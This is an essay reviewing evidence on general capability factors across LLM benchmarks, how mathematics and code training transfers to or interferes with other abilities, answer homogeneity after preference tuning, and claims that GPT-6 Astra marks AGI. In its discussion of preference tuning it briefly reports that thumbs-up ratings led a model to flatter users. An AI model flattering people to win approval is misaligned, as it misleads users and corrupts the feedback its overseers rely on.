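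The three factors were partly correlated. The correlation was 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, but only 0.22 between reasoning and predicting text, which could be due to chance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so the same training may improve some abilities and impair others. The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, though a second statistical method produced similar groups of tasks.

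*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed similar ones, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. A smaller factor covered knowledge and reading.

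On these figures, the trivia players were right to expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. But the choice of tests explains some of the difference. Nine of the 12 tests used questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Half of the 12 also had more than 500 questions, far more than people could answer without tiring, so luck affected the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

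The two studies are compatible, because a general factor can exist alongside narrower ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark gave the best combination of fit and prediction, while a general factor alone predicted answers less well. A model's overall strength therefore helps predict its answers, but each benchmark also measures something specific to it.

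### The dimension that separates Claude

Newer and harder benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines 39 of them into an index that measures model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the underlying scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. SimpleBench, the collection of trick questions, had a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 of the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. A model's score on a large set of trick questions is therefore fairly good evidence of its general performance, though its answer to a single one is not.

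The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights mostly on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on understanding video and on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. However, the analyst estimated the table's many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater than it was.

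Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same correlations. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

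If models' abilities rise together only because developers train for many tasks at once, scores on a task they haven't trained for may not follow the rest. Epoch AI therefore suggests testing models on something unusual that isn't in their training data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) came close to this by adapting three tests of human cognition. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes that can't contain any. Scores on the three tests correlated positively with scores on ordinary benchmarks, but the tests also measured something distinct. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.63 on a version of the box test that used only images and 0.99 when text accompanied them. The correlation is some evidence that general ability extends to less familiar tasks, though only ten models took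 the new tests, and developers may have trained them on similar puzzles.

### Missing kinds of test

Most of the benchmarks in these analyses have answers that a program can check. They contain almost nothing on writing good prose, making people laugh or judging what to say to someone who is upset. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ and describes the trait the index measures as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks. A model could get such scores and still write dull stories.

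There is a little evidence about humour. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* includes a task called Ruin Names, in which the model picks the one-letter change that makes the name of a film or band funny. Model size accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on this task, the highest share among the 19 tasks analysed. This agrees with the finding that models' explanations of cartoons improve along with their scores on science questions. But both tasks test whether a model recognises or understands a joke, so they don't show that its own jokes improve at the same rate.

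### Do the correlations only reflect size and date?

Large new models tend to beat small old ones at almost everything, and this alone could produce a general factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different types (0.68) as between those of the same type (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

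*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that adjusting for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between the 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The thesis argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for size, because it split into two in a statistical model that took size into account. However, a version of that model that only transformed the scores, without including size, produced almost the same split. Size contributes to the correlations, but the split doesn't show that size explains the whole factor.

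*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adjusted for release dates instead. Before this adjustment, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, so most of the general factor remained.

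Many entries on public leaderboards are slightly altered versions of a few base models, so thousands of entries may contain far fewer independent cases. To address this, Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with stricter and looser rules for removing similar models, and the results hardly changed.

Even if the factor reflected only a model's size and release date, a good answer would be useful to someone who knew nothing else about the model, because it would suggest that the model was large and recent. But most testers already know which model they are using and roughly when it came out. They can learn about its other abilities from a test only to the extent that abilities are still correlated after accounting for those facts.

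### Models of similar strength

Someone judging a leading model usually wants to compare it with other leading models, and correlations tend to be weaker in such a narrow group. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's general strength and an independent part that is specific to the test. If general strength has variance G and the specific part has variance S, the correlation between two tests is

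r = G / (G + S)

With G = 3 and S = 1, the correlation is 0.75. Among models closer in strength, G might be only 0.5. S is still 1, so the correlation falls to 0.33, although the tests and the way the models work have not changed.

Krakauer's analysis of separate periods is the closest to a direct test. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Both figures were higher than chance would explain, but chance alone can produce a large first component with so few models. When the later period's scores were shuffled at random, the first component still accounted for more than 58% of the variance in one case out of 20. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. This is possible, but seven models in each group are too few to establish it, and he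 had too few later models to test whether the decline continued.

Models from the same period can differ widely in strength. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4 both came out in 2023, but on Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100, Llama scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58. His results therefore support a general factor among models of similar age, but they don't show how strong it is among today's best models.

Krakauer also suggests that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. The correlations that remained averaged −0.24, but arithmetic alone would produce a figure like this. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the first component makes the remainders of each model's five scores add up to almost zero. A positive remainder on one test must then be offset by negative ones on others, and the average correlation is about −0.25 if the remainders vary by the same amount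 on every test.

### A factor without a single mechanism

A general factor describes differences between models and doesn't show that each model contains one general ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation of Spearman's pattern. If there were a thousand small, independent skills and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about half of their skills, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. The first component of five such tests would account for 60% of the variance, although none of the skills is general.

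Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical factor from a psychological factor that causes the correlations. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or only achievement, a distinction that matters a great deal under Chollet's definition.

The correlation is useful for judging a current model whatever causes it, but the cause matters more for predicting how future models will perform. If abilities rise together because developers train all of them, the correlation could weaken as soon as developers change their priorities. Controlled training experiments are a better way to investigate the cause, because researchers can change one part of the training and see what else changes.

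### One question and twenty

The correlations so far are mostly between whole benchmarks, often with hundreds of questions each. An informal tester may have only one question, and the answer to it depends heavily on that question's peculiarities. Suppose the average correlation between two questions, across models, is 0.1. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with n such questions:

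reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from what the questions have in common. It is also the correlation we would expect between this test and another of the same length with comparable questions. One question has a reliability of 0.10, and twenty have

20 × 0.1 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69

Five questions would reach 0.36 and a hundred would reach 0.92. Adding questions helps because what the questions have in common adds up, while their individual peculiarities partly cancel out.

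The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing equally well and that nothing else connects the answers. Hardy and colleagues found that real benchmarks violate the second assumption, since some questions remained correlated after the researchers accounted for the factors. Twenty rewordings of the car wash question would be an extreme case, because a model that fails one will probably fail most of the others. Asking the identical question twenty times doesn't help either, because it only shows how consistently the model answers that question.

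The result also depends on which models the tester wants to compare. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and the actual correlation would probably be lower among models of similar strength. If it were 0.02, twenty questions would have a reliability of 0.29.

A reliable test may still measure something narrow. For example, twenty different questions about objects that have to be at the destination would measure how well a model notices that requirement. GPT-5.4 would do badly on them, although it almost never missed the other kinds of hidden requirement.

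Suppose that half of the 0.1 correlation between such questions comes from general ability and half from a knack for that kind of question. A test of twenty of them still has a reliability of 0.69, but general ability accounts for only about 0.34 of the variance in total scores. Twenty questions that are each of a different kind, with only general ability in common, would have a correlation of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.51. All of that reliability reflects general ability, so the varied test measures general ability better even though its scores are less consistent.

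## What training on mathematics and code does to other abilities

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) called it the company's most capable model series yet for professional knowledge work, such as building spreadsheets and writing code. Users complained that its prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released ten months earlier. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a reviewer who also noticed a flatter tone and worse translations.

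Sam Altman answered the complaint at a meeting with developers in late January 2026. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He thought OpenAI had been right to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, but said it has "limited bandwidth" and sometimes neglects one thing while focusing on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

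If training for code makes a model write worse, a good programming demonstration is no reason to expect good prose and may be a reason to expect bad prose. Altman said that OpenAI had neglected writing, not that the coding work had damaged it.

### Did the writing recover?

In Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, professional writers compare models' answers to creative, business and everyday writing tasks. Surge AI says the judges include screenwriters, poets and speechwriters. It argues that quick votes by casual users reward prose that only looks impressive, but it sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in saying this. The ratings work like chess ratings, and the table shows them at two dates in 2026.

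| Model | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 990 | 955 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 1,029 | 991 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,022 | 980 |
| GPT-5.5 | not listed | 1,038 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 1,061 |
| Top model | 1,093 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1,118 (Claude Fable 5) |

GPT-5.2's rating fell by 35 points between the two dates, probably because newer and stronger models had joined the comparison. Only ratings from the same date are therefore comparable. In August, GPT-5.4 was 25 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol led it by 106 points, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's answer to GPT-5.2's about 65% of the time. OpenAI's models had evidently improved on GPT-5.2, but five models from other companies ranked above the best of them.

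Hemingway-bench has no rating for GPT-4.5, so it can't show whether OpenAI met Altman's target, but visitors to the Arena website have voted on both models. In the creative-writing ranking that Arena (2026) published in November, GPT-4.5 was 71st of 425 models, GPT-5.1 83rd, GPT-5.2 145th and GPT-5 163rd, with the three newer models set to high reasoning effort. No OpenAI model was in the top 15. The voters agreed with the complaint about GPT-5.2, but they liked GPT-5, released four months earlier, even less, so the weakness didn't begin with GPT-5.2.

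GPT-5.2 did, however, come third on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called this result surprisingly good.

### Neglect, interference and selection

Three explanations could account for a model that improves at code while its prose disappoints:

- Neglect means that the developer spent its effort on other things. Writing should then recover when the developer returns to it, without any cost to coding.
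- Interference means that training on code changes internal numbers that writing also depends on. A model should then get worse at writing when it receives extra training on code alone.
- Selection means that only abilities a program can check improve much, because developers can train those cheaply and at scale. Writing should then stay where it is while mathematics and code pull away.

The ratings best fit the neglect explanation. OpenAI's next few models wrote better, while the company also kept improving their technical work. Claude Fable 5, the model family that translated half a million lines of code for Bun, was also the professional writers' favourite in August, so strength in code doesn't rule out good prose. The improvement in writing also counts against the strict form of the selection explanation, since no program can check whether a story is good.

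Interference is harder to rule out. A developer might damage a model's writing with one kind of training and repair it with another, and outsiders would see only the final model. Size may also explain some of the difference in prose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made GPT-5.2 by training GPT-4.5 further. To isolate the effect of mathematics or code, researchers have to start from one model, train it on one subject and test it on others. Several groups have done this with small models.

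### Copying answers and learning from rewards

A developer can train a model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers token by token, usually ones written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Most of these experiments use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, normally 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others:

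advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in those with a negative one. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

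Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model not yet tuned as an assistant. All the extra training used mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote the answers, with its reasoning mode either on or off, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They gave every version four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The table gives the average percentage correct, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's printed averages don't match them.

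| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics damaged the abilities least related to mathematics, while reinforcement learning on the same problems slightly improved them. This evidence suggests that training on one subject can harm other abilities, but that the effect depends on the training method as well as the subject.

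Some of the damage is probably less serious than it looks. The fine-tuned versions scored 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval, which usually asks for a yes or no on whether a text contains invented facts. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these versions were probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. That is still a fault, but it is easier to fix than a loss of knowledge.

The benefit of reinforcement learning needs similar care. Huan and colleagues summarise it in a transferability index:

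index = (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

The index for the tests that need little reasoning is +29.3, but CoQA, the test about conversations, contributes 88% of it. The original model scored only 10.0% on CoQA, so a rise to 28.2% counts as a gain of 182%. The model's score on following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics does not seem to have harmed these abilities. None of the tests involved writing a story, a joke or a readable email, so the study doesn't show how the training affected the model's prose.

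The researchers also looked for the reason the methods differ. For each position in a text, they compared the probabilities that the trained and original models gave to the next token, using a measure called KL divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the same token, and the divergence is zero if the models agree completely. It was much larger after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, even on text unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of words that connect steps in an argument, such as "But" and "So". Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of many kinds of words, including ones irrelevant to the task. This makes sense, because a model that copies another model's answers has to adopt the other model's vocabulary and habits along with its mathematics, while a model that learns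 from its own attempts can keep most of its way of writing.

### Mathematics that helps puzzles and hurts coding

Reinforcement learning also affects abilities other than the one being trained. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on DeepScaleR, a collection of contest-style mathematics problems, and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested coding on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They tested puzzle-solving with knights and knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying, and zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house.

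| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 26.4 | 18.4 |

Training on contest mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered the average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on Countdown lowered the coding score to 29.6%. The researchers conclude that mathematics and puzzles both use logical reasoning, but that training on mathematics may interfere with coding, which needs a different kind of reasoning.

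After training on DeepScaleR, the model got better at one set of programming tasks and much worse at the other. A general loss of coding ability would have lowered both scores. Format is a likelier cause. The researchers gave the model three worked examples for MBPP and none for HumanEval, and they found elsewhere in the study that scores drop severely when the templates used in training and testing don't match.

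Format probably also explains part of the gain on puzzles. The original model solved almost no zebra puzzles, yet training on code alone raised its score to 31.2%. A version already tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5% without any of this training, and training it on mathematics lowered that score slightly. The knights and knaves puzzles give more convincing evidence of transfer, because training on mathematics raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 10.1% to between 24% and 27%, depending on the training data.

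That version also kept more of its coding ability, losing about two points after training on Countdown, compared with 38 for the original model. The original model kept nearly all of its coding score when it was trained on both kinds of mathematics. Severe interference in this study therefore occurred mostly when an untuned model was trained only on Countdown, a very narrow game.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models, which other people had trained with reinforcement learning, with their versions from before that training. Fourteen had trained on mathematics, code or both. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others.

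Averages like these can depend on a few extreme cases. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.12 points in coding and lost 23.31 elsewhere. If every model counted equally, this one would account for over half of the average gain and about 40% of the average loss. The details of training also mattered. Three models trained on mathematics from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model all improved in mathematics, but one also improved elsewhere while the other two got worse there.

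Because published models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of that 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, code, or questions that draw on knowledge of subjects such as law and finance. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with legal, financial or medical questions. Training on the knowledge questions did help with mathematics and code. The researchers think gains spread when two subjects need similar patterns of reasoning, though that doesn't easily explain why the knowledge questions helped with mathematics and code but not the reverse.

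The models' different starting points may explain why the finding that mathematics helps code seems to contradict the Countdown result. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason and present its answers by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so mathematics practice was less likely to disrupt how it answered programming questions.

### Training on puzzles and testing on mathematics

A stricter test of transfer leaves the tested subject out of the extra training. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo3-7B, an open model that had learned to follow instructions but hadn't been through reinforcement learning. They limited the extra training to four kinds of logic puzzle, such as Bridges, in which the player connects islands, and then tested the model on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

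The measure was pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. The experiment went in stages:

1. The original model scored 16%.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The original could solve almost no puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reinforce. The mathematics score rose to 23%.
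3. Ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles raised it to 29%.
4. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point as in step 3, but with a bonus for unusual correct solutions, raised it to 36%.

The total gain of 20 points is probably too large to be chance, although the individual steps of six or seven problems could partly be luck. On two other sets of mathematics problems, the best version beat the fine-tuned one by smaller margins, 54.5% to 48.5% and 49.6% to 46.3%. So training a model on one subject can make it better at another that the training didn't cover.

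The model probably learned from the puzzles to search for a solution and test it, and applied this to mathematics. It had already learned the mathematics itself in earlier training. The researchers trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning as calculating, checking, guessing, backtracking and so on. Before fine-tuning on the puzzles, the model's solutions to mathematics problems contained almost no guesses or backtracking. Afterwards, an average solution contained 2.0 tentative guesses and 4.0 checks.

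Two things limit the result. The model that wrote the puzzle solutions had been trained on mathematics, so it may have passed on habits from that training. Ordinary reinforcement learning also removed part of what fine-tuning had taught. Calculations per solution rose from 4.6 to 8.1, but guesses fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%, so the model carried out plans better but abandoned bad ones less often. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of this flexibility.

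In Maniparambil and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on another model's answers helped in a new subject, while in Huan and colleagues' study it did a lot of damage elsewhere. The two results are compatible, because logic puzzles are much closer to olympiad mathematics than olympiad mathematics is to talking about a story. The first study's results don't show whether puzzle training harmed the model's conversation or prose.

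### Same problems, opposite effects

The most recent of these experiments suggests that nobody can predict the side effects from the training data alone. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, released in October, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on about 48,000 of Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved and the other got worse.

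Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics, but Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and did better on graduate-level science questions than the version of Qwen trained by reinforcement learning. The worked answers came from a larger Qwen model, so they were closer to how the smaller one already wrote. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics improved Qwen's coding but didn't help with everything else. Cheng and colleagues agree that fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does, but they found forgetting with both.

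To explain this, they separate the choice of a strategy from its execution. If x is a question, z a strategy and y an answer, then

P(z and y, given x) = P(z, given x) × P(y, given x and z)

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by changing only how often the model chooses each strategy. Suppose a model tries algebra on 60% of questions and works through cases on the other 40%, and that the right strategy always succeeds. Training on problems that only algebra can solve might move the split to 95% and 5%. The model's success rate would then rise from 60% to 95% on a new task that needs algebra, and fall from 40% to 5% on one that needs working through cases. The same training produces transfer to the first task and interference with the second, and the size of each effect depends on how often the model used each strategy before training.

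In this example the model can still work through cases. Its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance on each attempt. With p at 5%, 32 attempts give an 81% chance. Someone who tries a question only once would probably think the model had lost the ability, when repeated attempts would show that mostly its preference had changed. If training goes on long enough, though, a strategy can almost disappear.

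Real solutions show some of this narrowing. The researchers sampled 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after training on mathematics, and used a language model to identify the strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, while the trained model used only one in all 16 answers.

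Training also brought out approaches that had been rare or absent. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though some of these strategies would probably have appeared in a larger sample. On BoxNet, training raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. More often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the original on one attempt but worse over 1,024.

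### Why so many answers are alike

Using fewer strategies may do little harm in mathematics, where one good method is often enough, but variety is part of the quality of open-ended writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using about 26,000 requests from real users that have no single right answer. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies also gave similar answers.

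*The Creativity Audit*, an anonymous test, gives a similar example from OpenAI's models. Four versions of GPT-5 given the prompt "write a story" produced nearly identical stories. The whole test covered only 24 pieces of writing, so this is just an illustration.

The loss of variety began before the recent emphasis on mathematics and code. ChatGPT was already repeating the same 25 jokes in early 2023, well before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a major stage of training. That kind of training may have made the problem worse, since reinforcement learning reduces the number of strategies a model uses.

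Preference tuning is a better candidate. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared stages of training and found that preference tuning made answers much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. This may be because preference tuning rewards a model for whichever answer raters are likely to prefer. If most raters mildly prefer the river metaphor to a stranger one, the model learns to use the river almost every time, even though the raters never asked for that repetition. *Artificial Hivemind* adds that models that score answers match people's ratings less well when people disagree, as they often do about creative writing.

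Preference tuning doesn't fully explain why different companies' models resemble one another. The models also learn from much of the same web text, which very often compares time to a river, and some developers train on other models' output. *Artificial Hivemind* tested finished models, so it doesn't show how much each training stage contributed. Measuring that would require sampling one model's answers to the same creative prompts after every stage, ideally with and without the training on mathematics and code.

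### The student who trained only for contests

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, compared today's models to a student who wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, and learns every technique. In the comparison, which he made in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train the model on all of them. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

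Sutskever's comparison describes a failure of transfer, which these experiments test. Hu and colleagues' results support it, because gains in mathematics and code didn't carry over to law, finance or medicine. The 7-billion-parameter coding model is an even more extreme specialist than Sutskever's student, since it got 23 points worse elsewhere. Two other results count against the comparison. Sutskever would presumably expect little from a model that practised only logic puzzles, but Maniparambil and colleagues' model more than doubled its score on olympiad mathematics after doing so. In the cartoon tests, DeepSeek's R1-Zero got better at explaining jokes after practising only problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

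The comparison with a student is also slightly misleading, because a person who spends 10,000 hours on contests loses those hours for everything else, while a developer can add other training alongside the contest problems. The developer's limits are money, computing power and staff, so Altman's phrase "limited bandwidth" describes the people at OpenAI at least as well as it describes the model.

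In *Verifiability*, an essay from the same month, Andrej Karpathy argues that traditional software automates what people can specify, while training automates what they can verify, and that this determines which abilities a developer can improve most easily. For a task to suit this kind of training, the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. Mathematics, code and puzzles meet these conditions, so models improve at them quickly. Models improve more slowly at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that depend on context and common sense. He thinks this is why the frontier of ability is jagged.

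This is a milder version of the selection explanation above, in which checkable tasks improve first and others more slowly. It fits GPT-5.2 well. It is also compatible with neglect, because a company short of staff has good reason to work on the tasks where progress is fastest and easiest to measure.

The best evidence against a stronger form is that writing does improve. GPT-5.6 Sol was 81 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on Hemingway-bench. In Arena's votes on creative writing, DeepSeek-R1 ranked 160th and DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from, ranked 190th, so a large dose of training on checkable problems was at least compatible with better-liked prose. (R1's training had included other material too, which may deserve the credit.)

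Some tasks can also be partly checked. No program can certify that a paragraph is good, but writers can choose the better of two, and preference tuning can train a model on their choices. This reward is slower to collect than an automatic check. It is also easier for a model to earn without writing better, as OpenAI found when thumbs-up ratings helped make a model flatter its users. Progress in writing therefore depends on good judges, and a benchmark based on quick votes may not detect it.

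The positive correlations between different benchmarks can't decide among these explanations, because developers train for many tasks at once.

### From small models to the largest ones

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, except for one of those that Hu and colleagues collected, which had 32 billion. They were trained on a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems, usually from one subject. Companies train their leading models on many subjects, with far more computing power, and then tune them further. A larger model may also have more room to learn new skills without losing old ones. These are good reasons to expect less interference in GPT-5.2 than in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on Countdown.

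The size and direction of the effects in these experiments are therefore poor guides to the largest models. Even direction is unreliable, since Qwen and Gemma models of similar size responded in opposite ways to the same problems. The experiments are better evidence that practice in one subject can improve another, that training can change which methods a model prefers, and that a change in answer format can look like a lost ability. None of these effects obviously depends on a model being small.

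R1-Zero is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on a large model. It started from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many as the Qwen model in Huan and colleagues' study. R1-Zero's progress at explaining cartoons is evidence against general damage from technical training at this scale. But DeepSeek's researchers reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and they added other training to make R1 more readable. A model can therefore get better at understanding jokes while getting worse at writing clearly, which is close to what GPT-5.2's users complained about.

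OpenAI could settle this question for GPT-5.2 by training two copies of the model, one with the extra coding work and one without, and putting equal effort into the writing of both. Writers who didn't know which copy was which could then compare their writing. If the copy with the coding work wrote just as well, Altman's explanation would be enough.

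## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman was more cautious when reporters pressed him. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report of the briefing quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said the term no longer had the contractual force it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Goldstuck writes in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra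 qualified, though he personally thought it did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't call the model AGI. Sam Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Huang did not define AGI. The Free Press Journal reports that he said more than 100,000 Nvidia systems trained the model, and Fortune (2026) notes that he had deleted an earlier post in which he gave the number as 300,000. According to TechSpot, he had already made an AGI claim in March and has also called the milestone senseless. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

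Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). Huang isn't wrong just because Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI, but nobody can check his claim without a definition. Astra can still be compared with the definitions in serious use, which concern efficient learning, breadth of ability and economic value.

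### Learning an unfamiliar game

Astra's supporters most often cite its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The benchmark follows his view of intelligence as efficient learning. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games draw only on basic notions such as objects and space, so general knowledge shouldn't help much.

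ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who failed makes the comparison harder for the model. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes, so pressing every button until something works lowers the score.

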